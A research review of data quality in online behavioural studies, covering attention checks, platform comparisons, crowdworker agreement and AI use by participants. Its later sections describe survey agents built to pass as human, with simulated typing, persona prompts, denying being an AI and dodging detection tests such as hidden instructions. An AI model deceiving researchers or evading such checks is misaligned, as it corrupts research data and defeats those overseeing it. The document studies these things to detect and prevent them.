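*Within-Subjects Attention Check Study* gave 543 students at an American university five attention checks in random order, and failure rates varied widely by check. Fewer than 2% failed questions such as whether the sky is blue, but 17.3% failed an instructional manipulation check. 19.5% gave the wrong answer to a language puzzle in which a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it's too small" and the student has to name the thing that is too small.

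On the two harder checks, 94 students failed the instructional check and 106 failed the suitcase puzzle, but only 15 failed both. About 18 would have failed both by chance if the checks were unrelated. A researcher using one check would therefore have excluded mostly different students from a researcher using the other. The study also tried to distract half of the students, for instance by making them remember a nine-letter string instead of a two-letter one. In the distracted group, 19.1% failed the instructional check, compared with 15.7% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance.

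Professional survey companies have found similar weaknesses. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gordon, who works for Prolific, and Cozzolino (2024) compared attention checks with separate measures of attention. Every type of check was related to some of these measures, but the most widely used type was very poor at telling high attention from low. Ipsos (2022) concluded from an experiment that failing trap questions is less closely related to data quality than many people had believed.

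Layout can cause failures too. The polling company YouGov checked whether people were reading by asking them to choose both "very interested" and "not at all interested" in a question about politics. Removing a line break between the instruction and the question raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points. The line break mattered mainly on small screens, where it may have pushed the instruction out of view, and 61% of respondents were using a phone, so some of the people who failed had probably read everything they could see. Moving the check from about 30 seconds into the roughly eight-minute survey to about five and a half minutes in also raised the pass rate by about 7 points, although the researchers had expected people to tire and do worse.

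The best evidence for checks comes from comparing answers with known facts. In *Beyond Leprechauns*, Moss describes a 2025 study by Reavey and colleagues that used four checks to find people who say yes to everything, and flagged anyone who failed at least two. The researchers also asked whether people had been scuba diving in the past year, which should be true of about 1%. Across three survey platforms, 38% to 61% of flagged participants said yes, compared with 3% to 5% of the rest. The checks clearly found people whose answers were worthless. But both the checks and the scuba question detect habitual yes-sayers, so the result doesn't show that the checks also find people who skim. Moss works for CloudResearch, which sells access to survey participants.

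### How strict to be

Moss suggests using four or five checks and one open-ended question in a study of 10 to 15 minutes, and choosing the threshold for exclusion based on the purpose. Suppose a study has five checks, and that a careful participant fails each one 3% of the time and a careless participant 40% of the time, independently.

| Rule | Careful people excluded | Careless people excluded |
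|---|---|---|
| Exclude after one failure | 14% | 92% |
| Exclude after two failures | 1% | 66% |

The strict rule suits a study of rare behavior, where a few random answers can outnumber the true ones. Moss cites a US government survey during the COVID-19 pandemic that implied millions of Americans were drinking bleach, a finding that disappeared once researchers screened respondents properly. The lenient rule might be better for comparing two debate formats, since it keeps nearly all the careful judges. Neither rule helps much if careless participants have learned to pass the checks.

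### Learning the checks, and learning from them

Regular participants see the same attention checks repeatedly. Moss notes that some checks become easy for people who answer the rest of the survey poorly. They only need to slow down when a paragraph looks suspiciously long or a grid contains an odd instruction. AI programs can also pass many of these checks.

In *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study*, students who said they had seen a type of check before were mostly no better at passing it. But they received course credit whether or not they passed, so they had less reason to remember the format than a Prolific worker whose payment depends on the answer.

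A trap question can also make people more careful afterwards. Hauser and Schwarz, in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, argue that participants learn from it that a question may be less simple than it looks. In their two online studies, people who had just answered a trap question thought more systematically about the tricky problems that followed.

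Kane and colleagues found no such side effect for mock vignettes. In three of their studies, a random part of the sample skipped the vignette, and the experiments worked about equally well with and without it. The two findings are compatible because a mock vignette asks a straightforward question about a passage and has no trick to make people suspicious. Kane and colleagues also measured changes in political opinion, whereas Hauser and Schwarz used problems that suspicion helps people solve.

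Judging a debate between an honest AI and a dishonest one seems more like solving a tricky problem than answering an opinion survey, so a trap question beforehand might make judges unusually alert to deception. That would be an easy improvement for a developer that plans to train its judges, but a researcher measuring how easily an AI misleads ordinary people would underestimate the risk.

### Reading faster than expected

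Reading speed, measured as words divided by time, has the advantage that participants don't see a test. But the researcher has to decide what speed is too fast.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, faced this problem while measuring how far AI models adjust their claims to suit what a user seems to believe. They had AI judges estimate how strongly each reply supported a claim, then compared those estimates with ratings from people on Prolific. In the harder of two rating tasks, 99 people made 1,883 ratings, and the median item was 340 words long. At 250 words a minute, a common estimate for adult readers,

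expected time = 340 / 250 × 60 ≈ 82 seconds

The median rater spent 49 seconds on an item, which implies

reading speed = 340 / 49 × 60 ≈ 416 words a minute

This speed is an underestimate for anyone who read the whole text, because the 49 seconds included choosing a rating. If that took 10 seconds, the reading speed was about 523 words a minute. These speeds are approximate because the median length and median time may come from different items. But 71% of the ratings took less time than the estimate for that item, so the pattern does not depend on combining medians.

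Most people in a Prolific sample are unlikely to read this fast, though some people do. Botas and colleagues regard the times as a sign of heavy skimming. The attention check results support this, since only 45% of the ratings met the requirement of passing both checks.

The threshold may still be too strict for this task. Raters had to judge how strongly a reply supported a claim, and they may need to read little more of a reply that opens by calling the claim a myth. Skimming would cause more errors where a qualification in the last paragraph changes the meaning. Comparing how often fast and slow raters agree with a carefully established answer would show how much rating quickly affected accuracy. Researchers could also time a few motivated people on the same items and base the threshold on their results instead of a general reading speed.

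Botas and colleagues set a minimum viewing time of a quarter of the expected reading time. For the median item this was about 20 seconds, and someone would have to read 1,000 words a minute to finish in that time. The minimum therefore stopped people from clicking straight through but still let them skim. Requiring the full expected time of 82 seconds would have kept the page open longer, but it would not have made anyone look at it.

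After the researchers applied their filters, 673 of the 1,883 ratings remained. A single person's rating correlated with the AI judges' estimate at 0.54, while the median of at least four people's ratings correlated at 0.77. Averaging removes much of the random error that careless reading causes, but it would not remove the error from a shared shortcut, such as everyone rating the tone of the first sentence.

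### What researchers can refuse to pay for

Checks could discourage carelessness if participants lost pay for failing them. Prolific lets researchers refuse payment for failed attention checks and exceptionally fast completion. To do so, according to the lab guide *Attention and Comprehension Checks*, they must tell participants about the exclusion rule before the experiment begins, use a type of check that Prolific allows, and choose manual approval when setting up the study. These conditions do not apply if researchers pay everyone and only exclude some people from the analysis.

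Whether the threat of rejection works depends on the odds of getting caught. In the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues, a 15% risk of losing the $4.50 fee would offset the 67 cents that a participant could gain by saving five minutes, and a lower risk would be enough for someone worried about their approval rate. But participants can skim the speeches without risking the fee as long as they pass the check. Because the required warning tells them to expect a check, the easiest response is to read anything that looks like one and skim the rest.

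Speed is a weak basis for rejection. The median rater in the study by Botas and colleagues went through the speeches at 416 words a minute, which the researchers estimated was too fast for careful reading. But that pace could hardly count as exceptionally fast when it was typical. Researchers can drop such ratings from the analysis, but that doesn't give the rater any reason to slow down. They also have no objective grounds for rejecting a rater who read every speech and then went with a hunch.

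### Reading without thinking

None of these instruments measures whether a person thought about the text they read. A judge can remember where each speaker said the gardener was and still side with one of them just because their speech was longer. A participant in a persuasion chat can read every message and reply ten times without considering whether the AI's statistics are true.

Asking people how motivated they are doesn't help much in identifying who is paying attention. In Oppenheimer and colleagues' first experiment, people who failed the attention check rated their own motivation at 5.5 out of 9, compared with 5.6 for those who passed.

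A more demanding test would be to plant a contradiction in one speech and ask judges whether they noticed any problem. Judges who found it must have done some thinking, but others might think hard and still miss it, so the test would measure ability as well as effort. Judges would also learn to look for contradictions in the next debate.

The judges in the detective experiment had passed a check on the story and had not read implausibly fast, but the rewritten speeches still swayed some of them. Those judges may have weighed the evidence and been convinced by a bad argument, or they may have read every word and picked the speaker who sounded more confident.

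## Crowdworker quality across platforms and against experts

Researchers can avoid some disengaged participants by choosing where to recruit. Recruitment pools differ a great deal, but much of the evidence comes from companies that sell access to them. Prolific staff, including the chief executive, published a comparison that ranked Prolific above its competitors. CloudResearch replied that the Prolific team had switched off many of CloudResearch's quality filters, and the team then added a second study with the filters on.

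### Five sources of participants

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) cite this dispute as a reason for running their own comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, without funding from any platform. They recruited 2,729 people in the United States for the same eight-minute survey. Some were psychology students earning course credit, and the rest came from Mechanical Turk, CloudResearch, Prolific and the survey company Qualtrics.

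Respondents counted as high quality if they failed no more than one of five attention checks, spent at least three minutes on the survey, wrote nothing nonsensical, and did not describe their own data as poor. Respondents other than students also needed an IP address and location that no other respondent shared.

| Source | People analyzed | High quality | Remembered which video they saw | Cost per high-quality respondent |
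|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 500 | 26% | 52% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | 505 | 62% | 82% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 496 | 68% | 83% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | 575 | 53% | 75% | $8.17 |
| Students | 555 | 53% | 73% | $0 |

The easiest check was multiplying three by four, which 98.4% of people on Mechanical Turk and 99.2% on Prolific got right. Mechanical Turk's low score came largely from two other conditions, neither of which directly measures attention. Of its respondents, 47% shared a location with someone else and 46% did not vouch for their own data.

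The question about the video is a useful cross-check because it was not part of the quality score. Respondents chose between three descriptions, so a guesser would be right a third of the time. If everyone who watched the video remembered it,

share guessing = 1.5 × (1 − share correct)

This gives 72% on Mechanical Turk and 25% on Prolific, close to the shares that failed the quality standard. Some people may have watched and forgotten, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the platforms.

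The pools also attract different people. The Qualtrics sample had an average age of 64, and two-thirds of the Prolific sample were women. Douglas and colleagues report that their conclusions held after they adjusted for demographics. A later comparison, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, found a similar ranking of the platforms. Participants passed an average of 2.79 out of three attention checks on Prolific, 2.36 on Qualtrics and 2.28 on Mechanical Turk.

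### AI agents and careless people

By 2026, researchers also had to ask whether their respondents were people. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as AI agents, and at most 1% on any other platform.

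The flagged responses were poor, like those of the simple scripted programs that have filled in surveys for decades. When the researchers gave three current chatbots the same survey, the chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every quality measure.

Differences between human respondents affected data quality several times more than agents or chatbot-assisted answers did. Direct panels, which recruit and manage their own participants, gave the best data, and marketplaces, which combine respondents from many suppliers, gave the worst. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), puts the cost of a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces.

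These findings suit Prolific, which runs a direct panel. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded the study, two of its authors work there, and a third used to advise the company. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had built an agent that evades standard checks, declined to collaborate. He objected that nobody outside Prolific can verify the results because the company has not given other researchers access to its detector.

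In a pilot, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. But the 125 surveys came from only five agents, one of which Prolific had built itself, so this is weaker evidence than the number of surveys suggests. If the detector flags few surveys on a platform, the platform may have few agents, or its agents may not resemble those five.

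*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates with different tests. The share of participants who failed ranged from 6% to 41% across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% among people the researchers had verified in person. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* gives the figures as 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

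If humans fail at the same 2.4% rate at home as in front of a researcher, agents would make up about 4% of the Prolific sample. The true share could be lower, since people may be more careless at home. The two studies disagree about how common agents are, but both find far more on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. Even the higher estimate for Prolific is much smaller than the third of respondents there who failed the quality standard used by Douglas and colleagues.

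### The dispute over Mechanical Turk

In 2022 the psychologists Webb and Tangney published a warning about Mechanical Turk after running a mental-health questionnaire there. They concluded that only 14 of 529 respondents (2.6%) were people who gave valid data. They wrote that this figure was not a judgment of the whole platform, but many readers took it as one.

Their best defense is that they followed common advice by accepting only workers with an approval rate above 95%, but this did not protect them. Later evidence suggests that the filter had stopped working. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* found that in 2024, workers who met the 95% threshold gave practically no better data than workers recruited without it. A newcomer to the platform could easily have trusted the approval rating.

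Cuskley and Sulik argue that Webb and Tangney's choices caused most of the participant loss. Of the 529 people, 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form and 44 gave up, leaving 156 who took part in the study. The 14 were 9% of that group. The 40% failure rate on the consent quiz was normal, since 25% to 45% of people in laboratory studies misunderstand parts of a consent form.

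The task was long and badly paid. It took up to 50 minutes, paid about $6 by Cuskley and Sulik's estimate, and asked participants to write at least 20 sentences about themselves. Webb and Tangney rejected some answers for repeating what others had written, such as that they expected to get married, though many young people would truthfully say this. Cuskley and Sulik compare Mechanical Turk to a newspaper's classified ads, where an employer wouldn't hire the first people to reply. They recommend paying a company to vet workers, or running a short first study and inviting back only those who did it well.

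Cuskley and Sulik's criticism makes the 2.6% figure nearly useless as an estimate for other studies. It is less reassuring about Mechanical Turk, because they estimate that about 40% of unfiltered workers give unacceptable data. They are right that researchers could have done better, but that does not improve the data from studies that relied on the approval rate. Mechanical Turk has closed to new work, but the dispute still matters to anyone reading the many older studies that used it.

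Webb and Tangney were probably wrong to blame bots. In *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026) investigated workers with a record of bad data between 2018 and 2023. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they showed these workers pictures of things that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time.

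The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, met real people, and found Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. Several of the researchers work for CloudResearch, which sells protection against such accounts, but this conflict of interest would not easily explain what they saw in the interviews. The interviews do not rule out that more capable AI agents have been completing surveys since 2023.

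### Vetting workers instead of answers

Approval rates are a poor measure of crowdworker quality because researchers almost never reject submissions. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, report that researchers using CloudResearch had rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions. Rejections are rare because many ethics boards forbid withholding payment and because checking the work takes time.

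CloudResearch therefore keeps its own record of each worker. It notes which workers researchers have privately barred from future studies, gives workers test questions from a large library so they don't see the same ones repeatedly, and looks for technical signs such as a disguised location. By 2022 it had assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and placed about 100,000 in an Approved Group and 65,000 in a Blocked Group.

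Hauser and colleagues recruited about 300 people from each group, and another 300 from an open sample with the usual 95% approval rate. Five of the six authors have ties to CloudResearch.

| Measure | Approved | Open | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Would pay more than $20 for a soda | 3% | 19% | 36% |
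| Admitted looking up answers against instructions | 3% | 15% | 26% |
| Difference between two versions of the trolley problem | 62 points | 43 points | 21 points |

Approved workers' higher scores on the checks are unsurprising, because CloudResearch had selected them with similar tests. The trolley problem is more informative, since it has no correct answer to learn. Participants said whether they would kill one person to save five, either by pulling a lever or by pushing someone in front of the trolley. About 85% of each group would pull the lever, but 22% of approved workers would push someone, compared with 43% of the open sample and 64% of blocked workers.

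The careless workers seem to have had a habit of saying yes, because fewer of them would have agreed to pull the lever if they had answered at random. Jaffe and colleagues also found this habit among workers with a record of bad data. In the open sample, the habit reduced the effect to 69% of its size among approved workers, so a study using that sample would need roughly twice as many people to detect the effect.

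The comparison by Douglas and colleagues supports the value of third-party vetting. Their CloudResearch and unfiltered samples both consisted of Mechanical Turk workers with the same minimum approval rate, and differed mainly in CloudResearch's filters. High-quality respondents made up 62% of the CloudResearch sample and 26% of the unfiltered sample.

Vetting happens before random assignment, so it avoids the bias caused by excluding participants after treatment. It also makes cheating harder and riskier. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, argues that a fraudulent participant on a closed platform must build a credible account over months, and loses it permanently if caught.

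However, a good record does not guarantee effort on a particular day. The raters who skimmed AI replies in the study by Botas and colleagues came from Prolific. Vetting removes people who can't or won't do ordinary surveys, but those who remain can still fail at a long, difficult task.

### Whom a vetted pool represents

CloudResearch's vetting slightly changed the demographics of the pool. Compared with a standard Mechanical Turk sample, the Approved Group had more women (60% vs. 54%), fewer Hispanic people (10% vs. 15%), and almost the same share of Democrats. But this comparison shows only that approved workers resemble other Mechanical Turk workers, who may not resemble the public.

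Matching a sample to the public on demographics may not make its attitudes representative. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared a nationally representative sample with a Prolific sample that closely matched the census on age and sex, and found that their attitudes to AI differed substantially. This matters particularly for persuasion studies, because people who view AI differently may also respond differently to an AI that argues with them.

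*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* found a similar trade-off among 13,053 people. Samples with demographic quotas were more representative, but their respondents were often less attentive. Adding two attention checks early in the study improved answer quality without making the samples less representative, so a researcher who needs ordinary voters could recruit a broad sample and screen it lightly.

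### Workers who agree with each other but not with experts

Screened and fairly paid workers can still give ratings that are useless for a study's purpose. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example from SummEval, a dataset in which 16 AI systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

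Narayanan had a language model rate the same summaries. Its scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.433 to 0.605, depending on which quality was rated, but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.025 to 0.073. Larger models agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowd, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the model's did, so a weak model does not explain the low correlation with the crowd.

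Each crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.613 to 0.628, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. By one standard measure, they agreed with each other more than the experts did in their first round of rating (0.49 against 0.41). The experts reached higher agreement than the crowdworkers only after a second round, in which the experts could see each other's scores.

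To find out what the ratings were tracking, Narayanan calculated how much of their variation went with a particular factor:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance alone would produce. SummEval is meant to compare systems, so the crowdworkers' ratings contained almost none of the information it needed.

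Workers could agree with each other without judging the quality of the summaries. If they all rated how interesting the news was, for example, all 16 summaries of an earthquake would score higher than all 16 summaries of a council meeting. Something like this may have happened in part, since the choice of article explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Most of the workers' agreement remains unexplained.

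Standard corrections for noisy ratings do not reveal the problem. The reliability of an average of k raters depends only on how well single raters agree, R₁:

reliability = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

With five workers and an R₁ of about 0.49, reliability is 0.83, which researchers would normally consider good. Correcting for noise in the ratings, by dividing by the square root of reliability, raises the average correlation between the model and the crowd only from 0.039 to 0.043. Recruiting more workers would not help, because averaging does not remove errors the workers share.

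Agreement among workers therefore does not prove that they engaged with the question. They may have taken the same shortcut, or worked hard on a different question from the one the researchers intended. Narayanan warns against concluding that the workers were bad, because SummEval screened them and paid them an average of $12 an hour. The experts' second round may also explain some of the difference, and the data cannot show which panel was right.

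Researchers can test for this problem by checking whether ratings differ between the things being compared, but only if they have the individual ratings. Narayanan examined 13 datasets that developers use to validate AI judges, and only SummEval allowed a full comparison of two groups of raters on the same items. Many of the others had only one identifiable group of raters or had merged the ratings into a single score.

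## Participants who use AI to answer

Attention checks rely on inattentive people giving bad answers. A participant can pass them by pasting the question into a chatbot, because the reply is fluent, relevant and usually correct. Researchers need other ways to find out how often this happens, and the evidence they need depends on how AI came to be used in the study.

### Three ways an AI can enter a study

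Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three cases of AI use in studies. In the first, a person takes part but asks a chatbot for help with some answers. In the second, a person opens a study and has an AI agent complete it. In the third, agents operate inside a recruitment platform and complete studies with no human involved.

Chatbot help is hard to recognize from the answers alone, since a real person holds the account and may have written some of them. The best evidence is a record of what the person did, such as their keystrokes or the chat itself. Researchers can also build an AI agent that answers on its own and see whether it passes a survey's checks, but this shows only that such agents could take part. To estimate how many do, researchers need a test that agents fail and people pass, and must try it on people they have met.

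The third case is the hardest to demonstrate, because agents would have to pass a platform's vetting and keep their accounts. But a person who has passed the vetting could hand their account to an agent, so the second case could also happen on a large scale.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a survey agent with two parts. One part reads the survey page and enters answers, with simulated mouse movements, reading times and typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. Each run started from a randomly drawn persona with an age, education, income, home state and party. The model received a prompt of about 500 words with instructions to answer as that person would, along with its own earlier answers, which helped it stay consistent.

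The best-known result is a 99.8% pass rate on attention checks. Westwood ran 20 checks from published papers with 300 personas each, and the agent failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. *How AI can rig polls* (2025), the press release from Westwood's university, Dartmouth, gives the same pass rate but mentions 43,000 tests. The larger number seems to come from the 43,800 answers that Westwood evaluated in the whole paper, across 139 questions. Only about one in seven of those answers was to an attention check. Other questions asked for things like state capitals or the persona's monthly rent.

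Westwood saved time by generating the answers without the part of the system that operates the survey page. The 99.8% figure therefore measures how well o4-mini answers attention checks, and a high score is unsurprising for a model trained to follow instructions. Westwood also ran the complete system on an example survey in Qualtrics, a common survey program, but not through a recruitment platform.

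The agent also hid that it was an AI. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and AIs to type the first five digits of pi, o4-mini typed 17 every time. It declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The second result is weaker evidence than the attention checks, because Westwood had used questions of this kind to refine the prompt.

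Other answers could have given the agent away. It named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. *Just Be Human* (2026) rebuilt the part of the agent that answers questions, using the same model and prompt with 200 personas. Of these personas, 84 answered "I don't know" at least once, which no human participant did. The researchers removed that option from the prompt because it would have made detection trivial.

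Westwood estimates that completing a survey with AI costs about 5 cents, while the typical payment is $1.50. Evading good tests for AI use can cost far more. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* identified five tests that few people but many agents failed. One checks for unnatural typing, and another includes an instruction in transparent text that agents read but people cannot see. Agents working alone with an expanded version of Westwood's prompt failed at least one test every time, as did six agents that outside experts had designed without seeing the survey.

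Another expert knew all the tests and could practice on the survey. This expert's agent was never detected by the four tests it tried to evade, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often therefore makes fraud less profitable, although cheaper models could reduce this benefit.

### The dispute over agents already taking part

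In February 2026, a letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) extended Westwood's warning to reaction times. For *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) gave 39 Prolific participants a task that measures how fast people respond to a target after a cue. Human reaction times usually include a tail of slow responses, vary more when they are slower on average, and resemble the ones just before them. Several participants' times lacked some of these features, which the researchers took as a sign of possible bots.

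In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalyzed the data, compared them with data from a similar offline task, and concluded that unusual reaction times do not imply bots. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for one task would cost more than it earned. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted the point about reaction times but presented videos of bots performing three standard tasks. They made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens the argument about cost. The videos show that bots can do these tasks, but again not how many bots are taking part in studies.

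Westwood and Frederick also replied to the letter in PNAS. They had audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI use, and described contamination as substantial. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis, and apparently did not apply routine quality controls before reporting a rate. They also say the rate is for presumed chatbot help, a different problem from the autonomous agents in Westwood's first paper.

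Rothschild and colleagues seem to overstate one objection, that nobody can validate the main claims because Westwood withheld the code. According to Westwood's October 2025 draft, the code that generates the answers is public, and only the scripts that enter them into Qualtrics are missing. Other researchers can therefore check the pass rate, but not how well the complete agent imitates a person using the page.

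Rothschild and colleagues also have ties to Prolific, which has a stake in the dispute. Gordon works there, and Rothschild used to advise the company. They submitted their reply to PNAS in February 2026 and posted it unchanged after the journal rejected it in May. Neither the ties nor the rejection undermines their main point, which is that agents may be able to pass a survey without being common. Westwood does not claim that agents dominate survey panels, and expects that nobody will be able to measure exactly how many there are. The objection is less useful as reassurance, because it relies on platform defenses that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

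### ChatGPT histories from 408 workers

The most direct evidence on whether participants use chatbots to answer comes from their chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on ChatGPT histories and records of completed studies donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,700 per worker.

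The researchers looked for ChatGPT messages that a worker had sent between starting and finishing a study. They found some in 12,564 submissions (1.76%). A language model then read these exchanges and judged whether ChatGPT had supplied any of the content the participant was supposed to provide. It judged that ChatGPT had in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). In a random sample of 100 submissions, the model's judgment matched the lead author's in 88.

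Of these workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on at least 2% of their submissions. Twenty-one people, about 5% of the workers, accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, more than 200 each. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. Assistance did not become detectably more common over the three years.

Workers usually asked for help with only part of a study, and 40% of assisted submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT. The help involved something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation, in 55.1% of assisted submissions, and ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-form answers in 52.6%.

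Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases where the researcher had decided on payment, the chat included the study's own instruction not to use AI. All 60 workers were paid. The threat of rejection might discourage other kinds of low effort, but it therefore seems to have been almost nonexistent here.

### How far the 1% figure can be trusted

Sehgal and colleagues observed only ChatGPT use, but 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. If workers used other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and never used both on the same study, the true rate of AI use would be 2%. For the rate to be 10%, unobserved use would have to be nine times as common as observed use. This is possible but would be surprising, because these workers had chosen to use ChatGPT every week.

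Everyone in the study was also a volunteer. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those later shared their Prolific records. Those 425 used ChatGPT about as much as the donors who didn't share their records. But heavy cheaters may have refused to donate their histories, and missing even a few would matter because a small number of workers accounted for so much of the assistance. If another 21 workers like the heaviest users had taken part, the rate would have risen to roughly 1.5%. Recruiting only weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate, however, since only about 63% of Prolific workers use it that often.

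The result applies to Prolific, which did well in most comparisons of platforms. It provides little evidence about agents, because a person who sends an agent to do a study doesn't have to exchange any messages with ChatGPT while it works. The records also end in February 2026, so they don't cover any later change in workers' habits due to better agents.

Sehgal and colleagues also asked 2,500 Prolific workers about AI use. Among those asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. Others took a list experiment, in which people report how many statements are true of them without saying which. Only some lists included the statement about AI, so the difference in average counts gives the share of people who had used it. That method gave 14.2%, which was not significantly different from 11.3%.

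These figures look too low. If 63% of the workers used ChatGPT weekly and 68.4% of those had used it on a study, at least 43% should have said yes. People may have forgotten a single question from years ago or not counted it as help, and the workers who donated their histories may have been unusual. Embarrassment may not explain the gap, since the anonymous method found little more. Whatever the reason, self-reports are a poor substitute for records. Even among 155 researchers who completed a survey about crowdsourcing for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), nine (5.8%) admitted using AI to fill in parts of it.

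### Why single studies find higher rates

Other estimates are much higher, partly because they count different things. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI in their written answers. They also cite an earlier estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize a text.

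| Evidence | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories | Workers who had ever had such help | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, direct question | Workers who said they had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Participants with at least one written answer that seemed AI-assisted | under 10% |
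| Xu and Malkin, Mechanical Turk | The same | over 80% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Workers who used a language model on one summarizing task | 33% to 46% |

Summarizing is dull for most people and easy for a chatbot, so participants are more tempted to use AI for it than for a typical survey. Sehgal and colleagues average over more than 127,000 studies, and probably few of them involved such tempting tasks. If one submission in 50 came from a study in which 40% of participants used AI, those studies alone would produce an overall rate of 0.8%. An average of 1% can therefore include studies with severe contamination, so a researcher needs the rate for similar tasks on the same platform.

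Some high estimates of AI use come from loose measures. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. A participant might copy a question to translate it or look something up, so the 45% is an upper limit on AI use. An earlier version, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), described up to 45% of submissions as evidently involving a language model.

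AI-generated responses can be a much bigger problem when researchers recruit without a platform. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey that its researchers advertised through clinics and social media. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

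### Detecting and preventing AI-written answers

The simplest precaution is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants, and none appeared to use it. But fewer than 10% appeared to use it without the request, so the difference could be due to chance. Even if the true rate with the request were 5%, a sample of 50 people would contain no cases about 8% of the time. Veselovsky and colleagues found that up to 24% of workers on their summarizing task still used a language model after being asked not to.

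It can also help to ask whether the respondent is an AI. In separate experiments with browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, Xu and Malkin found that the agents often identified themselves as AI or refused surveys meant for humans. Asking should therefore catch people who use an agent without much thought. But Westwood's agent, which was instructed to pass as a person, denied being an AI every time.

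Keystroke records are more useful than the text itself for detecting AI use, because human readers and automatic detectors both do badly on short answers. A long answer entered with one paste and almost no keystrokes probably came from somewhere else. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the team built to record keystrokes and used in three Prolific studies with 928 participants. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends storing only the pattern of input, such as typing or pasting, to protect participants' privacy.

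Participants who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it in leave no paste record, although their typing may look unusually steady. Disabling copy and paste doesn't stop them. Xu and Malkin also found that it lowered data quality on Mechanical Turk, possibly because people who would have pasted a chatbot's answer gave a careless one of their own instead.

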